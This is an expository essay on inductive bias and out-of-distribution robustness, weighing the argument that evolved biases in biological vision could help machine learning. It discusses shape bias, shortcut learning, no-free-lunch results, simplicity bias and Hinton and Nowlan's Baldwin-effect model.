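# Evolved inductive biases and robust generalisation: what biological perception offers machine learning

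## Inductive bias, robust generalisation and the argument from evolution

In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is everything other than its training data that makes it prefer one generalisation over another. An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, and training changes the strengths of the connections between them (the weights). Its inductive bias includes the architecture (which units connect to which), the starting weights, the learning rule, the objective and the order in which the examples arrive. Animals have inductive biases too, some of which may have evolved long before the individual animal was born. People and animals recognise objects in fog, in odd light and from unfamiliar angles, conditions in which a trained network can fail. The argument from evolution is that they can do this partly because natural selection built suitable assumptions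 about the world into their brains, and that engineers could make machines as dependable by building in the same assumptions.

Neural networks do very well on the tests that engineers usually give them. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that the network AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After training on 1.2 million images, it sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 classes with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the top five guesses. Later networks pushed the error below 1%. But the new photographs were of the same kind as the training photographs. A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a system learned from and the kind it meets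 in use, and robust generalisation means maintaining performance under such a shift.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Suppose a classifier learns from photographs in which shape and texture always agree, so that every cat-shaped thing has fur and every elephant-shaped thing has grey, wrinkled skin. A rule based on shape and a rule based on texture would both label all of these photographs correctly. More photographs of the same sort wouldn't help determine which rule the classifier learns, because both rules would label those correctly too. That has to depend on something outside the data, namely the classifier's inductive bias.

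The same point is easy to put in terms of probability. A prior is an inductive bias written as a probability distribution over what is likely before the learner sees the evidence. Both rules predict the labels equally well, so when Bayes' rule updates the prior on the photographs, the evidence cancels out:

P(shape rule | photographs) / P(texture rule | photographs) = P(shape rule) / P(texture rule)

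The learner ends up exactly as partial to one rule as it was at the start.

To find out which rule a learner has picked up, an experimenter has to test it on cases where the rules disagree. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created such cases with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Each person saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise intended to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

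This led to a measure called shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape, counting only those that follow either shape or texture when the two conflict. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's first choice for the elephant-skinned cat was "Indian elephant". The percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. The networks are also very old by now, so the results show that there was a gap in 2018 but not whether there still is one.

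Networks trained on ImageNet favour texture because it is nearly enough to predict the label. The same paper reports that a network limited to patches of nine by nine pixels, far too small to contain the outline of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. The researchers then made a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the surface style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On that version, the patch network's top-five accuracy fell to 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on these restyled images, with its architecture unchanged, reached a shape bias of 81%.

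Shape bias describes how a trained system behaves, and an inductive bias is only one possible cause. The repainted images moved a network most of the way to the human figure through data alone. So we can't tell from the human preference for shape alone whether it came from evolution or from years of visual experience.

### Shortcuts, and what "robust" is supposed to cover

Texture in the cat-and-elephant case is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simpler example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the positions changed,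 because it had learned to use the objects' location instead of their shape.

Every unit in the first layer of that network connected to every pixel. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image, which makes position hard to use. This is a clear example of a built-in bias producing the intended generalisation, though the same bias would be a handicap in a task where the correct answer did depend on position.

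Real shortcuts are messier. One classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Whatever advantage biological perception has, it isn't immune to shortcuts either. Geirhos and colleagues pass on a story about rats that appeared to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour, despite their crude colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

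(There is a wrinkle of vocabulary. The shortcut paper counts the training data as one of four components of inductive bias, alongside architecture, objective and optimisation method. The narrower sense leaves the data out, and the argument from evolution needs the narrower sense, because it concerns what would still differ between two learners if they had seen the same things.)

Robustness comes in several kinds, and a system can have one without another. Natural corruptions, such as noise, blur or poor contrast, degrade an image without targeting a particular model. ImageNet-C, a standard test, applies 15 of them to ordinary photographs. In a cue conflict, such as the elephant-skinned cat, two sources of evidence that used to agree point to different answers, even though the image can be perfectly clear. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, by search, so that a model gets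 it wrong while people see no relevant change. Because the alteration is tailored to one model's weaknesses, it shows that model's worst case, whereas a corruption test shows something closer to its average performance.

A network can become more robust to some distortions without becoming more robust to others. The network trained on repainted images beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every distortion the researchers tried, including several kinds of noise, but it was more vulnerable to blur. A claim that brains are "more robust" than machines therefore needs to specify which disturbances it covers.

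### Two loops of adaptation

A trait is innate if it develops without the relevant sensory experience. It may appear after birth, and it may be changeable. If an animal raised in total darkness preferred some visual pattern the first time it saw anything, at six weeks old, that preference would be innate. If a newborn recognised a voice because it had heard it in the womb, that recognition would be learned, even though it was present at birth.

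Evolution and learning can then be pictured as two nested loops. In the outer loop, selection over many generations determines what a learner starts with. In the inner loop, the learner adjusts to what it meets in its own lifetime. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) emphasises that the genome carries the results of the outer loop to the inner one. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes evolution as a "blind fitting process", a useful reminder that built-in knowledge can itself come from fitting data. On this view, an evolved bias reflects what worked for the animal's ancestors in their environment, and it is not guaranteed to suit a task such as reading chest X-rays.

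Artificial networks also have something like an outer loop. Engineers try architectures and training methods, then keep and publish the ones that score well, and later networks build on them. No network in serious use starts without inductive biases, so comparing biological and artificial perception means comparing two sets of biases with different histories.

The ventral visual stream is the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. It begins in the primary visual cortex (V1), where cells respond to edges in small patches of the visual field, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where cells respond to complex shapes and whole objects over much larger regions. The most studied ability here is core object recognition, which Wichmann and Geirhos describe as the fast and seemingly effortless sorting of objects into everyday categories such as cat, car or house.

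The two machine designs that matter most are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so once it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern anywhere. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets every patch draw information from every other in learned proportions. Attention by itself does not encode which patches are next to each other. *Inductive biases for deep learning of higher-level cognition* describes the difference as one of symmetry: shifting the input to a convolution shifts its output in the same way, while reordering the inputs to attention in any way reorders its outputs to match. A vision transformer therefore has less spatial structure built in and has to learn more of it.

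### The argument in five premises

Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, made the modern case for taking inductive biases from brains. Artificial networks, they argued, use rather nonspecific biases and often latch onto patterns that hold only in the training data, while brains cope all the time with drastic changes in what the senses deliver. They proposed that neuroscience could guide the search for better biases by constraining the architecture of networks and the internal representations that networks form. Neuroscientists have since carried the idea into a roadmap for AI safety. Spelled out in full, the argument from evolution needs five premises:

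1. Generalising beyond the data requires biases that fit the world.
2. Biological perception generalises more robustly than trained networks do.
3. Part of that advantage comes from biases built in by evolution, not from lifetime experience.
4. Researchers can identify those biases and put them into machines.
5. Doing so yields robustness that more data, scale or ordinary training does not supply as well or as cheaply.

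Premise 1 is theoretical, and the no-free-lunch theorems bear on it. Premise 2 is empirical and can go out of date. Premise 3 is easy to overlook. A person who has spent years watching solid objects turn, move and pass through shadow has had very different visual experience from a network trained on still photographs, and that difference might account for the whole gap. Premises 4 and 5 are claims about engineering and could fail even if the biology is right. An inherited bias might be real but too intertwined with the rest of the brain to extract, or engineers might extract it and find that training on another hundred million images works just as well.

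Premise 5 is the one practitioners dispute, because it concerns the resources required. The paper on higher-level cognition calls inductive biases "training data in disguise", with some biases worth more data than others. If that's right, a bias and a dataset are to some extent interchangeable, and the choice between them depends on which takes fewer resources to get. The only exception is when the available data can't distinguish the good rule from the bad one, as when every cat in the data has fur.

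### A warning from 1992

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) reached much of this argument from statistics, before modern deep learning, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They pointed out that a learner that assumes very little depends heavily on which examples it happens to see, and needs an impractical number of them before its results become stable. Their test case was reading any handwritten character that a person could read, in any style, size, position and lighting. They wrote that a sufficiently large training set for such a task "exists only in theory", and that important properties had to be "hard-wired", perhaps with some later tuning by experience.

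They also ran an experiment with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new image by finding the stored examples most similar to it, so its accuracy depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Using handwritten numerals on a 16-by-16 grid, they first counted the pixels on which two images differed. They then replaced this count with a measure of how far one numeral had to bend to match the other, with no penalty for sideways shifts. This measure came from a theory of how neurons code patterns, and it reduced errors markedly. A neural network trained on the same raw pixels did about as well as the pixel-counting classifier, so the brain-inspired measure of similarity helped more than a more sophisticated learner did. The experiment did not test distribution shift, because the new numerals were of the same kind as the stored ones, so it showed only that the bias improved accuracy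 on familiar material.

Geman and colleagues judged that learning to recognise objects in real scenes from examples was not feasible, because it would take too many. Twenty years later AlexNet did a good part of it with 1.2 million examples, so their forecast has held up poorly in that respect. AlexNet was a convolutional network, though, so it had some of the hard-wiring. They also distinguished interpolation, where the examples cover the space, from extrapolation, where they don't. Success on photographs like the training photographs is weak evidence of success at extrapolation.

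They recommended that engineers look to living brains for inspiration, in the hope of finding the biases that brains had "internalized" through phylogenetic and ontogenetic evolution, meaning the history of the species and the development of the individual. This treats together two processes that premise 3 has to separate. They also warned that it was "farfetched" to hope that networks would inherit the biases of real brains merely because their parts were brain-like, and that warning still applies. Three decades later, Wichmann and Geirhos likewise advise taking the "neural" in "neural network" with more than a grain of salt.

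### Copying the brain, or borrowing from it

People who say that AI should learn from biology can mean two different things. On the strong reading, the brain has particular biases that account for its robustness, and machines should have the same ones. The vision researcher Drew Linsley gave a reason for thinking so in a 2021 podcast interview with Imbue, an AI company. Human vision is subject to illusions, which no engineer would choose to build into a vision system. If illusions are side effects of something useful, engineers would be unlikely to invent that useful thing on their own and would have to find it by studying brains. Linsley contrasted this approach with the bet on huge data and no bias, which he associated with OpenAI, but he considered that bet worth testing and praised its results so far as "unbelievable".

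On the weak reading, biology is a source of hypotheses. A researcher notices a feature of the visual system, builds a version of it into a network and keeps it if it helps. It doesn't matter whether the brain does exactly the same thing, or does it for the same reason.

The weak reading is hard to refute because one good idea from neuroscience is enough to vindicate it, but for the same reason it implies little. The strong reading makes a falsifiable prediction. If a network with brain-like circuitry is robust to noise, a control network with an equally strong constraint unrelated to brains should be less robust. If the control does just as well, the researcher has found a useful constraint, but its resemblance to the brain does not explain the robustness.

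## Why generalising beyond the data requires a bias

Premise 1 is that a learner can't generalise beyond its data without a bias that suits the world. Mitchell (1980) gave an early argument that a learner needs some bias, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He counted as a bias any reason for preferring one rule to another apart from "strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). Without a bias, a learner can reject rules that get a training example wrong, but it can't choose among the many that get every training example right but disagree about new ones.

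### Six labels out of eight

A very small case shows how this works. Each input is a string of three bits, so there are eight possible inputs, and the learner has to label each one 0 or 1. There are 256 ways to do that. Suppose the learner sees six of the labels: 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0, while 101, 110 and 111 have the label 1. The inputs 011 and 100 remain unseen. Four of the 256 functions fit everything so far:

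| Rule for giving the label 1 | 011 | 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At least two bits are 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first bit is 1, and so is at least one other | 0 | 0 |
| The first bit is 1, or both of the others are | 1 | 1 |

If the learner chooses the first rule, it gets both unseen inputs right when that rule is true, both wrong when the second is true, and one right when either of the other two is true. If all four rules are equally likely, its average accuracy on these inputs is 50%. Any other pair of predictions gives the same average, because each possible pair of labels appears exactly once in the table.

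Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with k possible labels and m of n possible inputs seen, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, equal numbers of these functions assign each possible label. Here k = 2, n = 8 and m = 6, so 2^(8−6) = 4 functions fit.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the best-known of the no-free-lunch theorems. If all two-label problems are equally likely, every learner averages 50% accuracy on inputs outside its training set. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing between learning algorithms by testing each on data held back from training. Wolpert compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the algorithm that did worst, and found that each beats the other on equally many problems. Zhu and Rohwer (1996),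 in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, found in numerical examples that the limit also applies to cross-validation in practice.

All of this depends on the problems being equally likely. If the first rule in the table were true 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the learner that assumed the first rule would average 80%. A learner that does better than chance has in effect made a correct assumption about which problems it will meet.

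### Where the prior takes over

Bayes' rule shows where the bet enters:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well the rule fits the data, and the second is the prior. The shape rule and the texture rule fit the ordinary photographs of cats and elephants equally well, so only the prior can make one rule more probable than the other.

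Suppose the prior gives the texture rule a probability of 0.8 and the shape rule 0.2. The learner labels an ordinary cat "cat" with certainty, because both rules agree. For a cat with elephant skin, it gives the label "elephant" a probability of 0.8, which is the prior probability of the texture rule.

A single photograph of an elephant-skinned cat, labelled "cat", would change that answer a great deal. Suppose each rule allows for 1% of labels being wrong. The shape rule gives that label a probability of 0.99 and the texture rule 0.01, so seeing the photograph moves the odds from 4 to 1 against shape to about 25 to 1 in its favour. The prior determines the learner's predictions under the shift only because the training data contain no such photograph.

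The usual safeguard, a held-out test set, doesn't help here. Engineers normally draw it from the same source as the training data, where both rules are always right, so both would score 100% however large the test set was. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term underspecification for situations like this, in which models that pass the same test can behave quite differently elsewhere. Shortcut learning is one way this can go wrong, and Geirhos and colleagues suspect that it is common to all learning systems.

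### Is a preference for simplicity enough?

Even if generalisation requires a bias, biology may have nothing special to offer. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that Wolpert's average covers all possible datasets, nearly all of which are noise. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter is less than one in 500,000. Real datasets, by contrast, compress easily. So a learner with a general preference for simple rules might do well on most real problems without any bias designed for vision.

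They tested this by training a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, on tables about subjects such as airline delays. They turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, so the network's assumptions about images didn't help. It still predicted well, and the researchers could explain nearly all of its performance by how much the trained network could be compressed. They also generated strings of ten binary symbols from an untrained version of GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights. It produced simple, repetitive strings exponentially more often than complex ones, so the model had some preference for simplicity before any training.

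Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds that the preference can be soft. A hard bias forbids some rules outright, as a convolutional network forbids using different filters in different places. A soft bias keeps every rule available and merely ranks them. His example is fitting a curve with powers of x, where the learner minimises

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

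Here wⱼ is the coefficient on the jth power of x, and the penalty on it rises with j. If the points lie on a straight line, the learner fits a straight line, even though it could have used x¹⁵. It bends the curve only when doing so improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. In Wilson's comparison, this learner matched or outperformed both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order curve on both large and small training sets.

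There is a guarantee behind this. For a rule h and n independent training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

R̂(h) is the rule's average error on the training examples, R(h) is its expected error, P(h) is its prior probability and Δ is the range of the error measure. If the prior favours rules with short descriptions, any such rule that fits the data must generalise well.

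I think this argument succeeds for data from the same source, but R(h) is only the expected error on that source. If the texture rule has a shorter description than the shape rule, it gets the better guarantee, and the formula doesn't cover cats with elephant skin. Goldblum and colleagues don't claim that it does. They explicitly distinguish problems on which a learner generalises poorly from test samples that come from another distribution or from an adversary.

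Ebtekar and colleagues take the case for simplicity further. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it exactly, but its loss relative to any program in the mixture is bounded. If a program has weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most log(1/w), however much data there is. So if a specialised predictor, such as an evolved visual system, took 1,000 bits to specify, the general learner's total loss would exceed that predictor's by at most roughly 1,000 bits, which limits the advantage an inherited bias could give.

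Unlike Wilson's bound, this one doesn't require the source to stay the same. But it assumes the learner finds out the right answer after every prediction, and all 1,000 bits of loss could come just after the world changes. A classifier moved to a new hospital must predict before anyone supplies the answers, and that may be when the head start matters most.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, describe an extreme case in which a learner can't acquire a concept because its fixed language can't express it. Soft preferences avoid this by ranking concepts instead of excluding them, but the ranking still depends on the language.

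Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these points, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9. The first is the obvious guess, but the size of its family doesn't justify choosing it, because there are 361 functions of the form ax + b and also 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Theכubic family looks contrived to us, but it would look natural in a language with x³ − 4x² as a basic symbol. Any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, namely one that gives the shortest codes to whatever the prior makes most likely.

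Their solution is to measure simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, which for an animal includes what it inherits. On this account, an evolved bias helps make some rules simple for that animal, so a preference for simplicity and an evolved bias aren't really alternatives to each other.

The same paper shows that evolution cannot supply a bias from nothing. An illustration is an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the original population was spread evenly over all possible functions, only one survivor in 19 gets a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Survivors can beat chance on new numbers only if the starting population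 was uneven. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry made it uneven, because molecules fall into simple computing arrangements more readily than complex ones.

### When the simplest rule is the shortcut

A preference for simplicity is an incomplete answer to distribution shift, and it can also do harm. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and nearly always right, but it mistakes a polar bear for a swan. A rule based on shape is more complex but would classify the polar bear correctly.

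To find out which kind of rule networks learn, one experiment trained four standard vision networks on pairs of small pictures glued together. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half a car or a truck, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Either half was enough to get the answer (one network reached 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone). Shuffling the digits reduced the trained networks to guessing, but shuffling the vehicles had no effect on their answers, so they had relied entirely on the digits.

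In a second test, on artificial data, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed it from the data, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%. The networks therefore had enough capacity and examples to learn the complex features, and their preference for simplicity lowered their accuracy even without a shift in the data. Neither combining several networks nor training on adversarial examples solved the problem.

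These datasets are artificial, with an unusually sharp contrast between simple and complex features, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that real shortcuts are simple in the same sense. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) has since defined the effect rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than any in current use. Still, the glued pictures show that a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily lead to the feature that still works after a shift.

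### Architecture or starting weights?

If a learner needs more than a general preference for simplicity, the extra bias could be built into its architecture or its starting weights. Engineers have mostly looked to architecture. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two using meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts a network's starting weights and learning rates over many training tasks so that the network can learn a new task in a single step. They trained 430 models this way across four architectures: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, which read their input one piece at a time.

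In one task the network had to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each class. Random guessing would score 5%. The test characters came from alphabets the network had never seen.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Tuned start, all training alphabets | Tuned start, ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
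| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

With random starting weights, the convolutional network was more than 60 percentage points ahead of the transformer. With tuned starting weights, the lead shrank to about five points. On an easier task, learning a rule about 16 objects from five labelled examples, tuning nearly removed the differences between architectures. So tuned starting weights can give quite different architectures much the same bias.

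In the last column, however, where the outer process used only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost over 34 points and the convolutional network lost about five. The convolutional network's built-in spatial structure made up for much of what the training tasks left out.

In a third task, the networks had to learn remainder functions, such as the remainder after dividing by 7, from noisy samples. The outer process used divisors from 1 to 20, and the test used divisors from 21 to 40. Every architecture failed on the new divisors, with a mean squared error above 50, compared with less than 0.3 on the familiar ones. The tuned networks kept fitting curves that resembled those for the old divisors, and in every comparison they did worse on the new divisors than networks with random starting weights and ten steps of ordinary training. A bias that suits one range of tasks can be worse than no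 tuning outside that range, which is a reason not to assume that evolved biases will transfer to tasks our ancestors never faced.

### 128 numbers

Transformers now handle text, code and images, which seems to be good evidence that one general bias is enough. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models lose by relying on such a general bias. They changed the activation function, the curve that a network applies to the signals passing through it. They first tuned two curves on a single dataset, then froze them and trained new language models from scratch around them, carrying over only 128 numbers from the first stage.

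Across more than 6,000 models, curves tuned for a dataset improved results on all seven datasets, which ranged from web text and Shakespeare to Java code and school mathematics. The gains often didn't carry over to other datasets. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard curves on language and code, although curves tuned on language roughly matched the standard curves on mathematics. When the researchers scrambled the order of the text before tuning, the resulting curves worked very poorly, so the useful curves must have captured something about the text's structure beyond word frequencies.

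This is decent evidence that the no-free-lunch theorems matter somewhat in practice, even for problems people care about, but it is limited. The models had 40 to 120 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model in 2026, and the gains might fade with size. The experiments measured prediction on the same kinds of data, so they don't show whether a tuned curve makes a model more robust.

### A bias has to come from somewhere

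The bias does not have to be evolved. The 128 numbers came from a short round of training, and the starting weights in the Princeton-led experiments came from practice on related tasks. A network can learn even the preference for shape, the standard example of a human visual bias, from very little data. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained a small network to name abstract objects by shape. Each object was a pattern of bits for shape, colour and texture, and the untrained network treated the three about equally. After three examples in each of four categories, it matched entirely new objects by shape 80% of the time. Networks that learned names based on colour acquired a colour bias instead, and needed less data.

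They modelled the experiment on one in which 17-month-old children played with objects from four shape-based categories over seven weeks. Afterwards these children applied new names to objects of the same shape, while a control group did not. Premise 1 therefore holds, but it establishes only that a learner needs some bias that fits its world. That bias could come from ancestors, from an engineer or from the learner's own earlier experience.

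## How evolution can build a bias into a learner

What an animal learns dies with it. A mouse that has learned to recognise owls does not give birth to pups that recognise owls. Natural selection can still build something useful for learning into the genes, but it has to work indirectly:

1. Each organism inherits a starting state, which includes a partly wired brain and rules for changing it.
2. The organism learns during its life.
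3. How well it does after learning affects how many offspring it leaves.
4. The offspring inherit the starting state, with some mixing and mutation, and nothing of what their parents learned.

Selection therefore acts on a starting state through how well the organism does once it has learned. An organism whose starting state leans towards the right answer learns it sooner and with fewer mistakes, so that starting state tends to spread. This lean is an inductive bias. Sometimes a behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes innate this way. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. It needs only ordinary selection, although it looks as if parents were handing down what they had learned.

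### Twenty switches

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built the first computer model of the effect. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 arrangements is useful. All the others are equally worthless, so a near miss gives no clue that the answer is close. For simplicity, we can take the right arrangement to be the one with all 20 connections present.

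Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 makes the connection and a 0 leaves it out for good. A ? turns it into a switch that the organism has to set by trial and error. The first generation has 1,000 organisms, with on average a quarter of their genes set to 1, a quarter to 0 and half to ?. An organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its switches and stops if it hits on the right arrangement. Turney (1996), in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the formula for its fitness, which determines how often it mates:

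F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

Here i is the number of guesses the organism used. An organism with 20 correct genes needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed, so its fitness is 1. For organisms without any 0s, the formula gives these averages:

| Genes left to learning | Chance that a single guess is right | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
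| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | no guess needed | 20 |

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none. Learning changes this because each ? that mutation or mating replaces with a 1 doubles the chance that a guess succeeds, which raises fitness. Selection can therefore build up the correct combination one gene at a time.

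Learning also shortens the wait for the first success. If all the genes were random 0s and 1s, a population of 1,000 would contain the right arrangement about once every 1,049 generations. In the model with learning, about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no 0s (0.75²⁰ is 0.3%). They typically have about 13 switches to set, but enough of them succeed by luck that about one organism every two generations should find the right arrangement even before selection starts to help.

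In the original run the 0s soon disappeared. After 50 generations about 55% of the genes were 1s and 45% were still ?s. An organism with eleven 1s and nine ?s has an expected fitness of about 11.6, compared with about 1 in a population that can't learn. The remaining ?s disappeared slowly because, as the bottom of the table shows, organisms that can quickly learn the settings of a few switches gain very little from having them set at birth. Turney reports that when Harvey ran the model for 500 generations, the share of ?s kept falling but never reached zero, because random mutation kept bringing them back.

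### The haystack was easier than it looked

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if the right set of 20 genes turned up, mating would break it apart, so an organism with that set would leave, on average, fewer than one descendant that also had it.

Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, checked the calculation and found this was wrong. In the model, a child takes its genes from one parent up to a random cut and from the other parent after it. If a perfect organism mates with a random partner, the child is perfect about one time in 19, mostly when the cut falls near the end and the partner contributes only a gene or two. But a perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it gets about 20 matings for every one an ordinary organism gets. Since 20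 × 1/19 is slightly more than 1, a perfect organism's descendants multiply once it appears.

They then ran the model 100 times without learning, with 1,000 organisms each time. In 14 of the runs, the right genotype took over the whole population within 150 generations. With a little over 10,000 organisms, it was almost certain to take over eventually.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the numbers Hinton and Nowlan chose. An organism with ten ?s has 1,024 combinations to try and gets 1,000 guesses, which is just about enough. With 30 genes and the same 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations. In the original model, 1,000 learners making 1,000 guesses each get a million tries per generation, about as many as there are arrangements. Santos and colleagues calculated that roughly 100,000 organisms without learning would do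 as well. A guess is therefore worth about a tenth of an extra organism, which is less than the original claim that it can be almost as useful as a whole one. Still, a guess takes much less time and energy than raising an organism, so learning may well be the more efficient way to search.

As of 2014, Santos and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the Baldwin effect had occurred in nature. The argument from evolution can hold without that effect, because ordinary selection can build in a bias whether or not any ancestor had to learn the behaviour first. The model shows only that selecting organisms on what they can do after learning is enough to change what they start with.

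### When a built-in answer beats a learned one

Turney described the same process in the language of machine learning. An organism's bias is weak if its genes are mostly ?s, because it will accept whatever it learns from experience, and strong if they are mostly 1s and 0s. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, evolution favours a stronger bias because guessing takes time. Turney wanted to see what would happen if the problem with learning was instead that experience is unreliable.

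In one model, each organism had to label 32 inputs. A teacher gave it all 32 answers, each with a small probability of being wrong, and the test answers had the same error rate. An organism scored only if it matched the test answers on every input. For each input, it had two genes. One set a built-in answer, and the other set how strongly the organism preferred that answer to the teacher's.

| Errors in teaching | Learning only | Evolved mixture | Strength of evolved bias (0 to 1) |
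|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The fitness scale is set so that fully correct instincts would average 1.00. An organism that only learns does worse because it also copies the teacher's mistakes. The noisier the teaching, the more the population came to rely on built-in answers. But these answers had to become correct first. In the main experiment, the first organism with any success appeared in generation 5. When Turney started the population with strong built-in answers, about half of them wrong, no such organism appeared until generation 559, because the organisms mostly ignored the teacher who could have corrected them.

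More learning isn't always better for evolution. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that the genes improved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much. A plausible reason is that if every organism learns the task perfectly, good and bad genes lead to the same fitness, so selection can't favour the good ones. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* adds that selection among individuals does not optimise the learning parameter in Hinton and Nowlan's model. So I don't think we should assume that a living animal's mixture of built-in and learned ability is the best one possible, even for that animal.

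### Six billion bits

Hinton and Nowlan gave every connection its own gene, but acknowledged that real genes don't work this way. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses simple arithmetic to explain why genes couldn't work this way in a human brain.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which gives 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about three quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To specify where one connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The full list would therefore need

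10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

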